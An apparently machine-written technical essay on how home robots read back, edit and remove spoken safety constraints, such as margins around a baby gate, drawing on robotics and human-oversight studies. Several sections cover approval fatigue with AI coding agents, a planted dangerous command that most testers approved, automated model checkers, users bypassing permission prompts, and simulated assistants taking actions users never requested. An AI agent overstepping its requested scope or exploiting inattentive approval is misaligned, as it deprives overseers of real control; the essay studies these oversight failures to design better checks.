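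People's agreement is reasonable evidence that a handover constraint is right, because they can see whether the handle points towards them. It is weaker evidence for a safety margin, which may make no visible difference for months. Most participants also had experience in robotics, and they may have been more satisfied with less cautious settings. Half of them chose the fastest of three safety controller settings, and the other half chose the middle one.

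Safety ratings can stay high even when a robot makes errors. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) describes an experiment that deliberately added errors to where a robot aimed to grasp an object from a person's hand. The average safety rating was 4.03 without errors and 4.06 with them. When AR showed people where the gripper was heading, they moved their hand to meet it. The display helped them cope with the errors, but a designer looking only at the safety ratings would not have known there were any. A toddler behind a gate cannot compensate for a robot's mistake in the same way.

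### A test with planted errors

To test whether read-backs work, a designer can give people some wrong ones and count how many they approve. The test could use a mock hallway with two baby gates and a doll behind one of them.

Before the robot says anything, each participant records what they want by pointing to the gate, putting tape on the floor where the robot should stop, and writing down whether the limit applies at night and when the gate is open. Without this record, nobody could tell whether a margin of 0.4 m was an error. Participants should place the tape twice, some time apart, to measure how much their own answers vary, because the planted error has to be clearly larger than that variation.

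The participant then states the constraint aloud, and the robot gives a read-back. Most of the read-backs match the participant's record, while some contain one error:

| Part of the constraint | What the participant wants | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The white gate by the playroom | The wooden gate by the stairs |
| Margin | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| Scope | The limit always applies | The limit ends when the gate opens |

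The margin and scope errors in the table make the constraint too loose. The test should also include some that make it too strict, such as a margin so wide that it blocks the hallway, because Siu and colleagues' results suggest that people may miss loose constraints more often than strict ones.

The participant can approve the read-back, reject it or answer "I don't know", and must explain any rejection. A rejection counts as a catch only if the participant identifies the planted error, because someone who objects at random would otherwise seem vigilant. After an approval, the robot drives past the gate while a researcher holds a stop button, and the participant gets a second chance to object. This would show how many of the errors missed in the read-back people catch by watching the robot.

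Each group should see a different format, such as a sentence, a shaded map, an AR line or a preview of the closest approach. People who see only a map will probably approve the scope error, because a map can't easily show it. These approvals should still count as missed errors, because the robot would enforce the wrong constraint whether the user was careless or the format left something out.

Two rates summarise the results for each format and type of error:

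false approval rate = wrong read-backs approved ÷ wrong read-backs shown

false rejection rate = correct read-backs rejected ÷ correct read-backs shown

Designers should not combine the two into a single accuracy figure. Suppose each participant sees 12 read-backs, of which three are wrong:

| Participant | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |
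| Trusting | 80% | 2% | 79% |
| Careful | 20% | 10% | 88% |

The trusting participant has almost the same overall accuracy as the careful one but misses four times as many errors. Sensitivity, which Rosen and colleagues used, is a better single measure for comparing formats, but a designer still needs the false approval rate to judge the danger.

If half the read-backs contain planted errors, participants will soon start looking for them, which they wouldn't do at home. But if only one in 50 does, each person needs a long session to produce any useful data. It is probably better to recruit more people and show each of them only a few errors.

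A test with 60 people who each see one margin error would still give fairly rough results. If 24 of them approved the error, the measured false approval rate would be 40%, and the true rate would probably lie between 29% and 53%. Even if all 60 caught it, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The test would also cover only a single session, when people are likely to be more attentive than after a month of living with the robot.

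A designer can multiply the false approval rate by the software's error rate to estimate how many wrong constraints will reach the robot. If the software misreads 10 constraints in 100 and users approve 80% of the wrong read-backs, the robot will enforce eight wrong constraints. A better read-back that halved the false approval rate would reduce this to four, and so would software that misread only five constraints in 100, even if people checked no more carefully.

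## What repeated confirmation costs the user

Every read-back takes some of the parent's time, and a robot that learns a whole house may need dozens of approvals. The parent may check the fortieth read-back less carefully than the first, a decline in scrutiny that researchers call approval fatigue.

### What to count

A designer can measure the burden on the user in six ways:

| Measure | Example at the baby gate |
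|---|---|
| Prompts | Read-backs and questions per day |
| Seconds | Time from the start of a prompt until the parent is back at what they were doing |
| Interruptions | Prompts that arrive while the parent is bathing the toddler |
| Needless questions | "Which gate?" in a house with one gate |
| Missed questions | The robot settles on 0.5 m without asking, and the parent wanted 0.8 m |
| Rated workload | The parent's own score for effort, hurry and frustration |

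Missed questions belong on the list because a robot that never asks anything would do perfectly on the four measures above them.

Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025), in *COCORELI*, define needless and missed questions for software that places parts on a three-dimensional grid. COCORELI stores each instruction as a record whose fields start out empty, and it cannot place a part until every required field has a value. If the user has not given the colour, it asks. A question about a missing detail counts as necessary, and a question about a detail the user already gave counts as needless. Two ratios follow:

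precision = necessary questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = missing details asked about ÷ all missing details

The burden analysis gives only these definitions, and no users took part, but the main results show how many necessary questions the software failed to ask. When instructions described two parts and left something out, COCORELI asked about all the missing details, while a rival system using a language model about nine times larger asked about 84% of them. But COCORELI depends on the answers, and with its questions switched off it completed none of 20 test tasks.

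Under these definitions, a question is necessary whenever a detail is missing, even if the answer wouldn't change what the robot does. "Stay away from the baby gate" doesn't specify a margin, so a robot following them would always ask for one, even in a hallway wide enough for any plausible margin.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a measure that takes this into account:

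cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model rates the last two terms, reading effort and avoidability, from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the user has already answered the question, the software could look up the answer, the task doesn't need the answer, or the user can't provide it. Suppose "Which gate?" gets 0.1 for reading effort. In a house with one gate, it might get 0.9 for avoidability, which makes the cost 2.0. In a house with two gates, it might get 0.1 for avoidability, which makes the cost 1.2.

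To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgments little better than chance, so pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. The annotators only read transcripts, though, and the users in them were simulated.

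Asking users more questions also produces more wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), which did not involve robots, users answered 17.3% of questions wrongly and were unsure about another 9.6%.

### Workload in robot studies

Robot researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about their belongings, adds separate ratings for the burden of being interrupted and the burden of watching for gaps in the robot's knowledge. The second rating matters when the robot rarely asks questions, because the user then has to notice what it doesn't know.

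In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues measured how workload changes as questions accumulate. In an online study, 106 people answered a feeding robot's questions every minute or two, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video, and rated their workload after each one. Fourteen of them had mobility limitations, and three were occupational therapists simulating them. The researchers used the ratings to build a model that predicts workload from the recent questions and what else the person is doing. Their robot then asked how to pick up a piece of food only if the risk of choosing badly outweighed the predicted workload.

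In a test with a real arm and 19 people, this robot succeeded 26% more often than one that never asked. Workload rose 47% less than it did with a robot that always asked. This robot mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft and hard to pick up, and handled carrot and cantaloupe on its own.

The balance depended heavily on whose ratings the model had learned from. In simulation, a model based on people without mobility limitations led the robot to ask about 87% of foods, with an average success score of 0.67. A model based on people with mobility limitations, whose workload ratings were slightly higher, led it to ask about 33%, and the score fell to 0.34. A designer who sets the penalty for asking too high can therefore lose much of the benefit of asking. Individuals also differ, and the one participant with a mobility limitation in the real test gave low workload ratings to every version,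 perhaps because this person often asks for help in daily life.

Better timing can make a robot's questions more welcome without saving the user any work. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) had a robot interrupt 42 people building wooden structures. When the robot chose when to interrupt, it did so less often and people found it more considerate, but they didn't build any faster. A home robot could hold a read-back until a parent has put their toddler down, if it can wait safely.

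None of these studies tested whether people's answers get worse as questions accumulate. Two others suggest that attention fades. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), about 43% of repeat users of a coffee robot began to disengage, for example by walking off or looking at their phones. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people reacted less strongly to each successive mistake Laundrobot made. But neither study involved asking people to approve anything. The best evidence on approval comes from coding software.

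### Approval fatigue among programmers

Claude Code is an AI coding assistant that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

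Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. Testers blocked six that the check had let through. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught looks like approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Even if a designer removed enough prompts to keep everyone as alert as at the start, most dangerous commands would still get through.

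In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may read plans more carefully, since plans are rarer and easier to follow than raw commands. But a plan contains more that a user might want to change, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

Many users turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain what a command would do contributed to 31.

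In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could say afterwards that they had overseen an AI less closely, but might not notice it at the time. A robot therefore can't measure fatigue by asking parents whether they are still paying attention.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these figures to explain why it was making that alternative the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy their own files.

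### Would a parent do better?

A parent has several advantages over the testers. The robot's read-backs are about a familiar house and a child the parent cares about, and after the first few days there may be only a handful a week. But a wrong margin is harder to notice than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. A margin of 0.4 m looks reasonable unless the parent remembers wanting 0.8 m.

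In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% in the coding study.

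The refusal rate ranged from 12% for an unrequested call to the airport to 79% for a public post saying that the user was travelling. People seem to object when the description itself sounds wrong. A parent who meant the playroom might object to "I will stay out of the kitchen", but probably not to "I will stay 40 centimetres away".

These participants answered only 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond by the fortieth prompt or in the second month of use.

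### Forty constraints, four of them wrong

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a robot infers 40 constraints for a house, 10% of them are wrong, and it reads each one back for approval. If the parent catches errors at the rate in the coding study, the expected number still in force is:

40 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.136) = 3.46

So about 3.5 of the four errors remain. If the parent's chance of catching each error is independent of the others, there is a 56% chance of catching none at all. Other catch rates give different results:

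| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Errors still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Programmers after 50 or more prompts | 3.8 |
| 13.6% | All programmers tested | 3.5 |
| 17% | Programmers early in a session | 3.3 |
| 59.6% | Everyday users approving each action | 1.6 |

Yan's participants took an average of 7.9 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 40 read-backs take a little over five minutes. With a 13.6% catch rate, the parent would spend almost ten minutes on read-backs for each error caught.

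The table also shows that eliminating fatigue alone would improve safety little, because raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 17% removes less than a fifth of one error. Fewer prompts would make the robot more pleasant to live with, but most of the safety has to come from other measures.

### One review at setup

The robot could collect its constraints and show them all at once, perhaps on a map of each room. If people treat this like a plan, they may examine it more closely than they would 40 separate prompts. But a list of 40 rows could be as tedious to review as 40 prompts, and the review can't cover a constraint the parent states next month.

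People may also put off decisions when asked to set rules in advance. A second group in Yan's study could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts during the day instead of 18, but they did not reliably spend less time once setup was included. They also blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, about 40%. When a prompt did appear for one of these actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Some of that gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt.

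A robot's setup screen should therefore avoid offering "ask me later" as an easy way to postpone every choice. But the user still has to wait until the robot is at the gate to choose the margin.

A clearer display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully. A well-designed map could likewise make a parent more confident in a constraint that is still wrong.

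### Prompts only for risky or uncertain constraints

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that software should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. Suppose the robot applies this to constraints and reads back only ten of the 40, and those ten include three of the four errors. A parent who catches 17% of errors would find 0.51 on average. Checking all 40 at the lower catch rate would find 0.54, but take four times as long.

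The saving depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its errors. Yan also tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised needless prompts from 4% to 7%. The model had been confident about most of its mistakes. The robot should therefore also take into account how bad an error would be, as a loss matrix does, and read back the baby gate's margin even when its confidence in the number is high.

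A fixed limit on questions controls the burden more reliably than an instruction to ask sparingly. In simulated customer service, Zhang and colleagues found that such an instruction reduced the cost of questions by only 16%. Hard limits did much more, at a price:

| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
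| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers saved another 13% with little further loss. In these tests, software that reached its limit on questions carried on without asking. A robot that reaches its limit should follow the most cautious reading of the constraint, so that running out of questions doesn't lead it to take risks.

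*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If the robot learned from past approvals to stop asking about anything the parent usually accepts, it would also stop asking about actions that the parent had been too tired to check.

### A second model as checker

The 89% detection rate is for dangerous commands, which a model can often recognise from the command and its surroundings. It may not apply to wrong constraints, because a model can't tell from "stay 0.4 m from the baby gate" that the parent wanted 0.8 m. If an automated check did catch 89% of wrong constraints, an average of 0.44 of the four errors would remain, and the check would take none of the parent's time.

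A checker is more useful for catching constraints that conflict with the user's sentence or the map. It could flag a constraint placed on the stair gate when the parent said "playroom". It could also flag a limit that ends when the gate opens, since an open gate makes the toddler easier to reach. The checker should be a different model from the one that wrote the constraint, because two runs of the same model can make the same mistake.

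The protection a check provides also depends on what happens after it flags an action. In a third group in Yan's study, a model reviewed each action first and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three of the 11 that the task required. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Claude Code's automated check instead blocks the action, and the assistant usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. A robot's checker could similarly keep the stricter version of a disputed constraint in force until somebody resolves the dispute.

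### Cautious defaults that need no answer

The robot can also skip the prompt and enforce the widest plausible margin and scope, since a parent is likely to notice a limit that is too wide. It then stays 0.8 m from the gate day and night, whether the gate is open or closed.

Repeated confirmation leaves the user with a house full of over-wide constraints, and their margins add up. In the 1.2 m hallway, a 0.5 m margin from the gate leaves the robot 0.2 m to spare. Adding a 0.3 m margin from a coat stand on the opposite wall blocks the robot, although it could pass with either constraint alone. An owner whose robot gets stuck every morning may switch the constraints off, much as programmers switch off their prompts.

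Caution also does not fix every kind of error. Suppose two of the four wrong constraints have too small a margin, one has too narrow a scope, and one is attached to the wrong object. Wide defaults correct the first three, but the fourth still leaves the real hazard unprotected unless the robot notices the ambiguity and avoids both objects.

Suppose also that six of the 40 defaults turn out to block a job. The robot then asks six questions over its first weeks, which at 7.9 seconds each take 47 seconds instead of five minutes. Each question concerns a place where the parent can see the problem. But each one asks the parent to loosen a safety limit while the laundry is waiting, when affirmation bias and impatience make a "yes" more likely. The robot should therefore first check that some reduction would be enough, then request only the smallest one that lets it through.

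## Editing and removing a constraint

A parent watching a robot pass the baby gate may say "not so close to the gate." What the robot should change depends on the limits it has stored and on what it has just done.

| The parent says | Situation | Meaning | Failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not so close to the gate" | The robot has no limit for this gate | A new constraint | Grows |
| "Not so close to the gate" | The margin is 0.5 m and the robot kept to it | A wider margin | Grows |
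| "Not so close to the gate" | The margin is 0.5 m but the robot passed at 0.3 m | The robot broke a limit that was right | Stays the same |
| "You don't need to go all the way round" | The margin is 0.8 m | A narrower margin | Shrinks |

In the third case, a wider margin would hide the fault. If the software has drawn the gate 0.2 m too far back, a margin of 0.7 m gives the right distance today, but the outline is still wrong. Before it edits anything, the robot should therefore compare the distance it kept with the distance it had stored.

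A correction can also enlarge the failure set in one place and shrink it in another. "I meant the wooden gate" adds a limit at the stairs and removes one at the playroom. The robot should add the new limit before removing the old one, so that a misheard word or a failed update leaves both gates protected.

### How FLEX edits a list of preferences

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to turn a user's corrections into edits to the list of features that a robot arm's planner uses to score possible paths. A feature is a measurable quantity, such as the distance from a laptop. The corrections change only the list, and the robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

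Suppose the arm is carrying coffee, and its list includes the distance from a wooden bowl that doesn't matter. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then takes three steps:

1. ADD: The model checks whether the list already covers the correction. If not, it names one new feature, the distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
2. GENERALIZE: The model summarises the reason for the correction in a sentence or two and compares each feature with that reason. The laptop feature becomes the distance from electronic devices.
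3. MASK: The model goes through the features one at a time and drops those that the task doesn't need. Here it drops the bowl.

The system runs ADD first so the other two steps can process the new feature, and MASK last so it evaluates each feature in its final form. In any other order, the system would have to repeat steps to reach a consistent list.

FLEX edits preferences, but a designer could apply the same steps to a list of hard constraints, where GENERALIZE would enlarge the failure set and MASK would shrink it. The researchers did not test this. Dropping a hard constraint by mistake would be more serious than dropping a preference, because the robot could enter a place the user has forbidden rather than just take a worse path.

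FLEX also does not use how much change the user asks for. It uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify which object matters, and makes no use of "even further". "Give it a bit more room" is probably one of the most common things a parent would say about a margin, but FLEX has no step for handling it. A system with a written record for each constraint could increase the recorded margin, then tell the parent the old and new distances.

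### FLEX compared with adding alone

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features. In a simulated kitchen, for example, a robot had to avoid a hot stove and kettle but could ignore the fridge. The score is 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst.

| Edits the correction called for | FLEX | ALGAE |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 |
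| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 |

In a third method, the same language model, GPT-4o, rewrote the whole list at once. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest for the simplest case, adding one feature. Current models might need less help, but separate steps would still have a practical safety advantage because a designer can set a different confirmation rule for each step.

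The steps were less reliable than the scores suggest. When the researchers ran each step separately, 105 times each, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error.

An error in the list doesn't always show in the robot's path. The researchers illustrate this with a sequence of five corrections to an arm carrying coffee. In the fourth scene, a phone lies right next to the laptop. The arm's list includes only the laptop, but avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from the phone, so the user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." This sounds like a prohibition but calls for no edit. In the fifth scene, the laptop is gone, and the arm carries the coffee over the phone. A parent could be misled in the same way if the robot avoids a toddler only because the toddler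 is standing at the gate.

In simulated sequences with coffee, a candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right preference after one or two corrections and kept it as it received more. The other methods got worse over time because they accumulated irrelevant features or fitted the latest scene too closely.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm, five in a row with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they wanted, and leaving other behaviour unchanged. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

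The researchers told participants which preference to express, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the ideal path next to the robot's current one. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant the study tested whether FLEX could recover a known, widely shared preference from people's own wording. The study can't show how often FLEX would generalise further than a person wanted, because participants weren't expressing their own preferences. Semantic constraints are often personal, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

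### Edits that go further than the user meant

In FLEX's simulated scene, the software lists each object's properties. The laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". If a model based the constraint on "metal" instead of "electronic", it would still protect both devices, so the user would not notice the mistake until the arm kept the coffee away from a metal spoon.

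The same sentence can also produce broader or narrower rules. In the researchers' opening example, one remark about the laptop is enough to produce a rule about electronics. In their five-scene example, the rule covers only the laptop until the user complains about the phone. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) reports this as a general weakness. Its software infers the reason behind a person's demonstrations and uses it to decide which new objects to treat alike. The paper warns that language models may vary unpredictably in how abstract a reason they infer. The software also has no calibrated measure of confidence and no option to withhold an answer.

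Knowing the reason still helps. GIFT was 20% better than the next best method at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer on two harder tasks, and 7% better on two easier ones. Without the inferred reason, the same language model often failed to recognise new objects that mattered. A parent can improve the edit by giving the reason. "Stay away from the gate, she can reach through the bars" suggests that a playpen with bars matters too, and that a solid stair gate may not. If the parent gives no reason, the robot could ask for one, then name the objects it plans to include. "I'll also stay away from the playpen and the cot" is easier to check than "I'll stay away from child safety equipment."

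Extending a permission too far is more dangerous than extending a prohibition too far. A robot might treat "you can go past the playroom gate" as permission to pass every gate, including the one at the top of the stairs. An overextended prohibition might make it avoid a playpen for no reason, which someone will probably notice. Software can therefore reasonably generalise prohibitions, but it should apply permissions only to what the user named.

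MASK carries a similar risk. In the laptop example, the user never mentioned the bowl, but the model dropped its entry anyway. That makes sense for a list of preferences, where an irrelevant entry distorts the path. But if a house has 40 constraints and the model reviews them all after each correction, a 1% chance of wrongly dropping each one means it would drop at least one about a third of the time. A correction about the laptop should never delete a limit on the baby gate. If an old limit seems to have become irrelevant, the model can suggest removing it.

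Retraining a model on a correction can have even wider effects. In experiments on language models, *RLVF* (2024) found that existing ways of training on a user's verbal feedback also changed the models' behaviour in situations where the feedback didn't apply. Its method reduced this substantially by also training on examples of behaviour to preserve. A robot that keeps each constraint as a separate record avoids the problem, because changing one record doesn't change the others.

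### Why subtracting a region fails

If the parent now says, "The gate is gone, you can pass," Santos and colleagues' system can't act on it, because the system only adds regions to its failure set.

Erasing the gate's region from the map would also erase any part of another constraint's region that overlaps it, because the combined failure set doesn't record which constraint forbade which piece of floor. Suppose the region around the gate covers 1.5 m², the region around a coat stand covers 0.8 m², and they share 0.3 m². The failure set then covers 2.0 m². Subtracting the gate's region leaves only 0.5 m² of the coat stand's 0.8 m², although the parent asked to remove only the gate's limit. If a wall or a table leg stood inside the gate's region, the subtraction would erase that too.

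Removal is also difficult because the image model still receives the old sentence at every update, so it would keep restoring the gate constraint as long as the camera could see the gate. A removal sentence could even add a constraint, because the image model detects whatever the words describe. Given "the gate is gone, you can pass", it might detect a gate and mark the floor around it as forbidden.

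To remove a constraint properly, the robot needs a stored link from each utterance to the region it produced. It can then delete that entry and rebuild the failure set from the rest. Feng and colleagues' design has most of what this requires, because it keeps the instructions separate and uses the lowest of their scores. If the gate's score is −0.1, the coat stand's is 0.3 and the wall's is 0.4, the overall score is −0.1. Removing the gate raises the overall score to 0.3 and leaves the coat stand's full margin in place. The change would take effect at the filter's next step. However, Feng and colleagues did not test removal, and in their experiments they gave every instruction at the start of the run.

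Some filters take the constraint as an input, so a user removes it by leaving it out of the input. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user specifies what to avoid with an image, and a different image changes the constraint without retraining the filter. Tabbara and colleagues' filter does the same with a sentence. But in the table-wiping task, when a controller steered the arm straight at an object that the sentence hadn't mentioned, the arm reached it in only 56% of runs. After a user removes a constraint from such a filter, the robot may still avoid the object some of the time, and it has no record to show why.

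The robot should also treat the two parts of the parent's sentence separately. Its camera can check that "the gate is gone", but only a person can give the permission in "you can pass", and the gate's absence doesn't imply that permission. Without the gate, the toddler can get into the hallway, so the robot may need to slow down there even though it no longer has a gate to steer around.

### Recomputing the filter after a removal

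A filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability must be recalculated after the failure set shrinks. Santos and colleagues start each calculation from the previous solution. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that this method gives the exact result when the failure set grows, and a result somewhere between the old solution and the exact one when it shrinks. The filter therefore never becomes too permissive, but it might keep the robot off floor that it may now use.

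Their formula shows when this could happen. After a removal, it treats a state as safe if the robot can avoid the remaining failure set and end somewhere that was already safe under the old solution. A robot beside the former gate can drive to the middle of the hallway, so the floor by the gate becomes available. But suppose the parent lifts a ban on the playroom, carries the robot in and shuts the door. The robot can't reach any floor that was safe before, so the filter would treat the whole playroom as unsafe even though no limit applies there.

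Such cases seem to be rare. Herbert and colleagues nearly always got the exact answer, and had to choose an unrealistic starting point to make the calculation fail badly. But starting from the old solution may not save time after a constraint is removed. In a simple example, it took 9.3 seconds when the failure set shrank, compared with 6.0 seconds when starting from scratch. When the set grew, starting from the old solution took 6.0 seconds, compared with 6.4 from scratch.

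*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) offers a better method for removals. The robot treats all unseen space as an obstacle, so its failure set shrinks as it explores. At each update, the software gives newly freed space fresh starting values and keeps the old values elsewhere. The result still never counts an unsafe state as safe, and the fresh values would solve the problem of the closed playroom. In simulation, updating only the affected states took about 1 second on average, compared with 21 to 52 seconds for a full calculation, and left the filter too cautious in about 0.5% of states or fewer.

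Bajcsy and colleagues' robot counted space as free once it had sensed that space, and the same calculation should work when a user frees space by removing a constraint. The software has to identify exactly which part of the floor became free, so it again needs a stored region for each constraint.

A slow update is much less dangerous after a removal than after an addition, because the robot's old filter is too strict while it waits for a removal but too loose while it waits for a new limit. A designer can therefore take a few extra seconds to check a removal without exposing anyone to the hazard. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) adds that if the calculation starts from a cautious solution, every intermediate result stays cautious, so a robot can use the partial results safely.

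### Undo, exception, suspension and deletion

"You can pass" doesn't specify how long the permission lasts. The robot needs at least four kinds of revocation:

| Kind | The parent says | What the robot does | When the limit returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | "No, put it back the way it was" | Restores the version before the last change | Depends on that version |
| One-time exception | "You can go in this once" | Ignores the limit for one trip | When the robot is back outside |
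| Suspension | "Ignore the gate until Sunday" | Keeps the record but stops enforcing it | At the stated time or event |
| Permanent deletion | "We don't need the gate any more" | Takes the constraint out of use for good | Only if someone states it again |

Undoing a change can make the robot stricter as well as looser, since undoing a deletion restores a limit. "Undo" is also ambiguous when two people have made changes. If one parent widens the margin and the other then shortens the list of forbidden rooms, "undo that" from the first parent probably refers to the margin, although it wasn't the latest edit. The robot should name the change before reversing it.

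An exception that lets a robot enter a forbidden area should last until the robot has left. Suppose the robot may enter the playroom once to fetch a toy. If the exception expires when the robot crosses the doorway, the robot will be in a forbidden area with the toy in its gripper, and the filter will either push it out by the fastest route or stop it next to the toddler. Likewise, the robot should leave the area before a suspended limit comes back into force.

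People often don't make clear which kind of revocation they mean. In FLEX's five-scene example, one correction is "Wait, ignore the bowl now", and FLEX drops the bowl from its list. This does no harm with a bowl, but if a parent says "ignore the gate now" while carrying a toddler upstairs, "now" probably means the next few minutes. When the words fit more than one kind of revocation, the robot should choose the one that ends soonest and tell the parent, "I'll go through this once." If the parent wanted a longer exception, they will find out on the next trip and can correct the robot then, whereas they might never learn that it had deleted a limit they wanted to keep.

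### Who may remove a limit

A toddler's older brother may want the robot to bring his toy car out of the playroom, and he can say "you can pass" as clearly as his parents can. The designer has to decide whose permission counts. One reasonable division is:

| Person | May add | May remove |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or parent | Any limit in the home | Any limit the household has set |
| Child | Limits on how close the robot comes to the child or the child's things | The child's own limits, but none that a parent set |
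| Visitor | Limits about the visitor's own body and belongings, for the length of the visit | The visitor's own limits |
| Employer | Any limit in the workplace | Limits the employer set, but a worker's limit about their own body only with the worker's agreement |
| Manufacturer | Built-in limits | Built-in limits, but none that users set |

In the table, more people may add a constraint than remove one, because anyone near the robot may notice a danger or want it to keep its distance. A visitor who is afraid of the robot shouldn't need the owner's permission to say "stay away from me." The employer's row is the most debatable. A worker's personal limit protects the person the robot would hit, and an employer who argues that the limit stops the robot from delivering parts can move the delivery point without removing the limit.

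To apply these rules, the robot has to identify the speaker. Voice recognition may be enough for adding a limit, since a mistake there usually makes the robot too cautious. It is less reliable for removing one, especially if a recording or a sibling's imitation could fool the software. A robot could accept new limits from any voice but require the parent's phone or a code before deleting a limit that protects the toddler.

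EU Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, sets binding rules for the manufacturer's part of the table from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software.

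This fits a design with two layers. The manufacturer sets limits, such as the top speed near people, that must keep the robot acceptably safe without the user's help and that no spoken instruction can loosen. Users can add and remove their own limits on top of these. If a manufacturer relied on a parent's instruction to keep the robot from hurting a toddler, deleting that instruction could lead to a hazardous situation.

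The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, so it may not cover every home robot. International standards divide robots differently, with ISO 10218 (revised in 2025) covering industrial robots and ISO 13482 covering personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

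### Should removing be harder than adding?

The simplest argument for stricter confirmation of removals is that a mistaken removal can do more harm than a mistaken addition. With the same penalties as for the hallway margin (20 for leaving the toddler unprotected, 4 for needlessly blocking a delivery and 1 for asking a question), the robot should ask about a removal whenever the chance that it has misunderstood is above 5%, but about an addition only when that chance is above 25%.

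For a stricter check, the robot should ask a question that the parent can't answer with an automatic yes, such as "Which limit should I remove?", or describe the result, such as "Then I may drive through the playroom while she's in there." An extra "Are you sure?" isn't enough. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through when asked for approval, and a parent who has just asked for a removal has even more reason to say yes. The robot can also offer a smaller change, such as one trip or a narrower margin, which would satisfy many parents who say "forget about the gate."

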